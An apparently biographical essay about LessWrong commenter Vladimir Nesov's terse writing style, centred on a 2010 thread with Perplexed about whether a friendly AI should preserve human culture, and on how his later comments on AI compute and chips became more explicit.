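A year after cousin_it had wanted mathematics from Nesov instead of informal remarks, another member could not follow the remarks. In 2010 this member and Nesov argued for several days in a thread under a short animated film about a robot that turns the moon into a computer, and Nesov eventually described at some length how he wrote and why.

The critic was apparently the user Perplexed. Stored copies of the thread omit most names, but Nesov labels the critic's lines "P." and his own "VN" when he quotes the exchange.

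### Museums and optimization

Perplexed had joked that Americans didn't steal an Egyptian obelisk for their capital but built a newer and bigger one. He said a friendly AI (one designed to act on human values) would treat human culture the same way. If shown a picture of kittens playing with yarn, it would come up with something "better", such as sentient crickets playing baseball. He saw some value in preserving endangered species, languages and parts of human culture simply to preserve them. He asked whether it was so insane to want a machine to respect things that are authentic but less than perfect.

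Nesov answered, "You don't want to elevate not optimizing something too much as a goal". He added that working on the top-level goal "unpacks this impulse as appropriate".

Perplexed said he did not understand this at all. He couldn't tell whether "too much" belonged with "optimizing" or with "want", or which impulse Nesov meant. Nesov gave the example of a city that replaces old buildings with better ones and may lose an architectural masterpiece, so people sense that the subgoal of replacing old buildings shouldn't have too much power. He considered it a mistake to turn that intuition into a general rule against optimizing too strongly. In his view, someone who pushes a subgoal too far has probably forgotten the overall goal and should return to it.

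The explanation is clear enough, but it answers a point Perplexed had not made. He had been talking about which values to give an AI, specifically the ones that lead people to build museums and send out anthropologists, and had not been thinking about over-optimizing. He wrote that if optimizing led to bad results, the fault lay in the values and not in the amount of optimizing. He then added a note to his comment, explaining that Nesov had read the phrase about respecting the authentic as a plea to optimize less. "Believe me. It wasn't," Perplexed wrote. He called the conversation a comedy of errors and suggested deleting it.

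By this point, Nesov and Perplexed both thought that an agent with the right goal should pursue it fully, though neither noticed how much they agreed. They still disagreed about what an AI should value, specifically whether preserving things belongs in the goal. Nesov pointed out that keeping an object in a museum means not using its atoms for something else. He allowed that this could be the best use of the atoms, but he considered "preserving stuff is valuable in itself", the reason Perplexed had given, a wrong reason for it. The conversation turned to Nesov's writing before they could argue this out.

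### "Simply no fun"

Nesov replied to "Believe me" with "I can't believe what I don't understand." Perplexed told Nesov he should stop responding to comments he didn't understand. Nesov wanted to go on, arguing that even inefficient communication eventually succeeds if people keep talking. Perplexed agreed to discuss the communication itself and gave his opinion of it.

He wrote that he had formed the same impression in several earlier conversations. He said Nesov was apparently very smart and seemed to think that this made him a good communicator, but was one of the worst on the site. He called Nesov "terse to the point of incomprehensibility", said Nesov seized on interpretations of other people's words that were "both bizarre and unshakable", and described talking with him as "simply no fun".

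Another member found this surprising. He rarely had trouble understanding Nesov, and when he did, a few minutes of thought usually let him reconstruct the meaning. He thought Perplexed expressed his own ideas well but was poor at understanding other people's. He also suggested that people communicate in different styles and think well of those who share theirs. If so, members' opinions of who writes clearly should fall into clusters. Because friendships could produce clusters too, he proposed asking people to rate anonymized passages. Perplexed liked the idea, but neither seems to have tried it.

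Perplexed took the criticism well. He had read only about two-thirds of Yudkowsky's main series of posts and thought he might be missing local jargon. He had also noticed that AdeleneDawner, another participant, could sensibly answer a paragraph of Nesov's that Perplexed had not understood. He now wrote that Nesov was "not objectively poor at communicating—only poor at communicating with me".

Nesov conceded more than his defender had. He generally agreed with the description, except for the claim that he thought himself a good communicator. He called himself "a bad writer, somewhat terse and annoying", and said he disliked the sound of his longer pieces, such as blog posts. He said he compensated by trying to understand what he was talking about, so that he could give more detail when asked, often over several comments. He thought his unreliable intuition made him worse than average, for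 someone at his level, at quickly grasping things that were not clearly presented. But he said he was good at eventually reaching the correct understanding and gave up earlier positions easily, provided nobody ended the process too soon.

This last part partly supports the complaint about bizarre interpretations. It also explains why Nesov kept wanting to continue conversations that the other person found exhausting, since he saw the first misreading as an ordinary early step.

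He also said that he liked "hyper-analytical" conversation and wished more people practiced it, although he understood that most would not enjoy it. When Perplexed asked what he meant, he explained that anyone in such a conversation may ask for an explanation of any concept, even one that "any good person" supposedly knows already. He added that the participants stay on one specific topic, even if the topic they left was much more important.

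### K, V and the missing reading

One paragraph of Nesov's self-description baffled Perplexed again, and Nesov took several days to expand it. In the expanded version, person K says something confusing and person V replies, "I think you're wrong." V's guess is reasonable because people are often wrong, but this time K is right and was only unclear. K then remembers the reply as a personal attack and dwells on how unjustified it was. Nesov thought K should treat the matter as purely technical, post a clarification that rules out V's guess, and move on.

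Perplexed kept the letters and filled in the step he thought Nesov had skipped. K says A and means X. V takes A to mean Y, and disagrees with Y. What happens next depends on how V puts it:

- If V writes "If by 'A' you mean 'Y', then I have to disagree," K corrects the misreading and they both go on.
- If V writes that he disagrees with Y, K is confused, because he never said Y.
- If V writes that he disagrees with A, K has no clue that Y exists and has to reconstruct it from V's reasons.
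- If K's comment also made claims B and C, and V likes to be succinct and writes only "I disagree" with a few brief reasons, K cannot even tell which claim is in dispute. In fact none of them is, since V objects to Y and neither person has mentioned it.

Their own conversation about museums is a good test of both accounts. Nesov's first comment belongs to the second case. He argued against making it a goal to optimize less. Perplexed had not proposed that goal, and Nesov did not say that he thought Perplexed had. Perplexed needed a question, a longer explanation and some thought to discover the misreading, much as his analysis would predict.

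Perplexed then did what K is supposed to do in Nesov's account. In a single comment he explained what he had meant and denied what he hadn't, but the two did not move on. Nesov later said that he learned from the denial only what the phrase did not mean, and that he would rather discuss Perplexed's current statements than his earlier beliefs. This is a fair description of the comment's last line, but Perplexed had already explained his meaning plainly in the paragraph above it.

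AdeleneDawner apparently also objected that if people are often wrong, V is too, both about whether K made a mistake and about how best to correct it. By this argument, V needs to explain his reasoning before he can expect K to accept the correction.

Perplexed had the stronger argument. "If by 'A' you mean 'Y'" adds only a few words, so V can be considerate and still be brief. But V can write that phrase only if he notices that A might mean something other than Y, and people who misread a comment usually think they have understood it. When he doesn't notice, K has to make the correction. Nesov's advice not to take offense is sensible then, but it is advice for K, and Nesov was usually in V's position.

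The episode also shows that Nesov could supply detail on request, as he claimed, since Perplexed understood the expanded version well enough to answer it in the same terms. But Nesov found writing it "too long and no fun", and admitted that he had first answered other comments that felt less like work, so a reader who needed an explanation could not count on getting one soon.

### Who the comments were for

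Perplexed suggested that Nesov would have less tedious work if he "refrained from making cryptic comments in the first place", since neither he nor his "victims" would then have to make them understandable. Nesov replied that he liked commenting the way he did and did not find it tedious. He said that a comment could still do some good because some people would understand it even if the person he was replying to did not, and that anyone else could avoid the harm completely by ignoring everything he wrote.

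Nesov also asked how the word "victims" fitted with the earlier concession that he was unclear only to Perplexed. Perplexed saw no conflict between the two statements. Nesov explained himself in two long sentences about "filtered evidence". He meant that if his comments burden some readers and help others, mentioning only the burden is misleading. The point is a good one, although Perplexed could have cited the sentences as an example of his unclear writing.

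The best evidence for Nesov's view comes from 2009, when Wei Dai took the no-update idea from Nesov's comments and restated it as a theory that other people could use. At least two people in the 2010 thread could also follow Nesov. But Dai had to restate the idea, and few readers could have done that. Nesov is also harder to ignore than he suggested, because when he disputes someone's claim in public and that person doesn't reply, other readers may assume that the objection stands.

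An argument made against someone else in a later thread also counts against Nesov. The thread dates from about 2011, since one participant, who was 19, compared his situation with Nesov's "two years ago". He wrote long, obscure comments and asked readers to be charitable. Another member replied that at least 20 people would probably read anything posted on LessWrong, and asked why all of them should decipher what the writer could have made clear beforehand. By the same reasoning, if 20 readers each need three minutes to reconstruct one of Nesov's comments, they spend an hour on it in total.

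Nesov took the side of the complaining readers in that thread. He told the 19-year-old that even willing readers could not understand him, because he gave too little information for a clear interpretation. Someone with deep insights who leaves only cryptic remarks looks just like someone talking nonsense, and without further evidence Nesov considered nonsense more likely. This does not quite contradict Nesov's defense of his own style, because he had promised to explain himself when asked, whereas the 19-year-old said he could not motivate himself to be clearer.

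The 19-year-old saw the difference too, writing that Nesov "had actual formal technical understanding and results and still couldn't easily communicate his ...", while his own intuitions had no such grounding. He admired Nesov's approach to decision theory, but complained that Nesov tended to dismiss ideas as "bullshit" when they were not. Dai asked for examples and got none. Nesov still thought the complaint might well be true. He had once spent a lot of effort on confusing ideas from elsewhere without accumulating anything useful, and one and a half to two years earlier he had retreated to building up technical skills that he understood well. He said that perhaps he needed a separate category for ideas he would keep out of his mind without being too confident they were nonsense.

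### Repetition instead of nuance

Much later, on the relaunched site, a member told a post's author that his writing was so nuanced that it was sometimes almost impossible to understand. The member agreed with "Vladimir", evidently Nesov, and endorsed the phrase "bane of clarity" as a description of nuance. He argued that ever finer distinctions matter less and less but take readers at least as much effort as before. He added that they are also more likely to be imaginary, just as an instrument pushed to its limit shows mostly noise. The post's author rejected the first point entirely and thought the second exaggerated. He apologized for being curter than usual for brevity's sake.

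A comment apparently by Nesov then recommends redundancy as the opposite of nuance. The first sentence should be enough to convey the idea, the second should make it inevitable, and the third should head off a misinterpretation that no reasonable person would make. Afterwards the writer might present the idea again in a dialogue or lecture. A detailed account should break down into smaller points that make sense on their own.

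That is a case for simplicity rather than brevity, and Nesov seldom wrote this way in 2010. He said then that his unusually full answer to Perplexed was "dumped in redundant quantity without regard for resulting style". His first comment about museums would have needed at least two more sentences to meet the later standard.

### An early comment and a recent one

An early example comes from what appears to be his imported Overcoming Bias account. Another commenter had wondered how to make sure that people understood a warning, and whether they would need a warning about the warning. Nesov replied, "That's the problem with discrete reasoning. When you have probabilities, this problem disappears." He linked to Lewis Carroll's dialogue about a tortoise that demands one more premise before accepting each conclusion, but he didn't explain why probabilities help. Another comment from the account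 explains that infinitely many tiny probabilities can add up to a finite one, so a person can consider doubts, doubts about those doubts and so on, and still reach a reasonable conclusion.

His correction of the text that confused power with energy, written around late 2024, is very different. After showing that 1,000 American households could not be the right figure for a data center's power use, Nesov continued, "So you likely mean the amount of energy". To test that reading, he divided the power used per chip by the useful operations it performs each second, which gives the energy per operation, and multiplied by the operations needed to train Meta's Llama-3-405B. The result was 41 million kilowatt-hours, or a year's electricity for about 3,800 households. In a footnote he tried the original GPT-4 instead and counted only the chips' own consumption. He called this method incorrect, but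 it gave 900 households, close to the published figure.

This is nearly the form that Perplexed had asked for in 2010. Nesov says what he takes the writer to mean, answers that version, and looks for a mistake that would explain the number. Anyone who disagrees can point to a particular step. In a footnote in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, he is similarly careful with the phrase "16K GB200", which might refer to more than 16,000 chips. He checks that his conclusion would hold even with four chips to a board.

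The subject probably accounts for part of the change, because the size of a training run is easier to explain step by step than the meaning of "authentic". He still didn't explain his vocabulary. Asked how the Chinese company DeepSeek had happened to spend just enough computing power to match GPT-4, Nesov began, "Selection effect." He added one sentence explaining that if an earlier DeepSeek model had been this good, people would be asking about that one. He then argued that the real difference in cost was about threefold, not twentyfold, in a paragraph that is hard to follow for anyone who doesn't know what "overtrained" means or how an H800 chip differs from an H100.

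Disagreements could go more smoothly when the claims were specific. In spring 2025, Nesov, in *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, discussed a paper which found that training a model to reason improves its first few attempts at a problem but makes it less likely to succeed over many attempts. Another member, ryan_greenblatt, called this "relatively clearly false" for programming competitions, where OpenAI's o3 did better with 50 submissions than the older o1 did with 10,000. Nesov replied by working out what those two results would imply if the paper were right. ryan_greenblatt's objection was about as blunt as anything Nesov wrote in 2010, but it was specific about the claim, the subject and the evidence.

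In the same period Nesov posted a technical comment about new Chinese chip systems, then another that began "The relevance is" and explained why the news mattered. In 2010 Perplexed had complained that even when he could understand Nesov's sentences, he could not see their relevance. More recently, a reader called the public data in Nesov's work "fantastically aggregated" and welcomed someone's criticism of Nesov's interpretations because such criticism seemed rare.

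Nesov continued to write short comments. In 2025, he answered another member's phrase "confidence / effort ratio" with a single sentence pointing out that effort measures cost, not value. In another comment, he wrote that LessWrong "doesn't punish, it upvotes-if-interesting and then silently judges".
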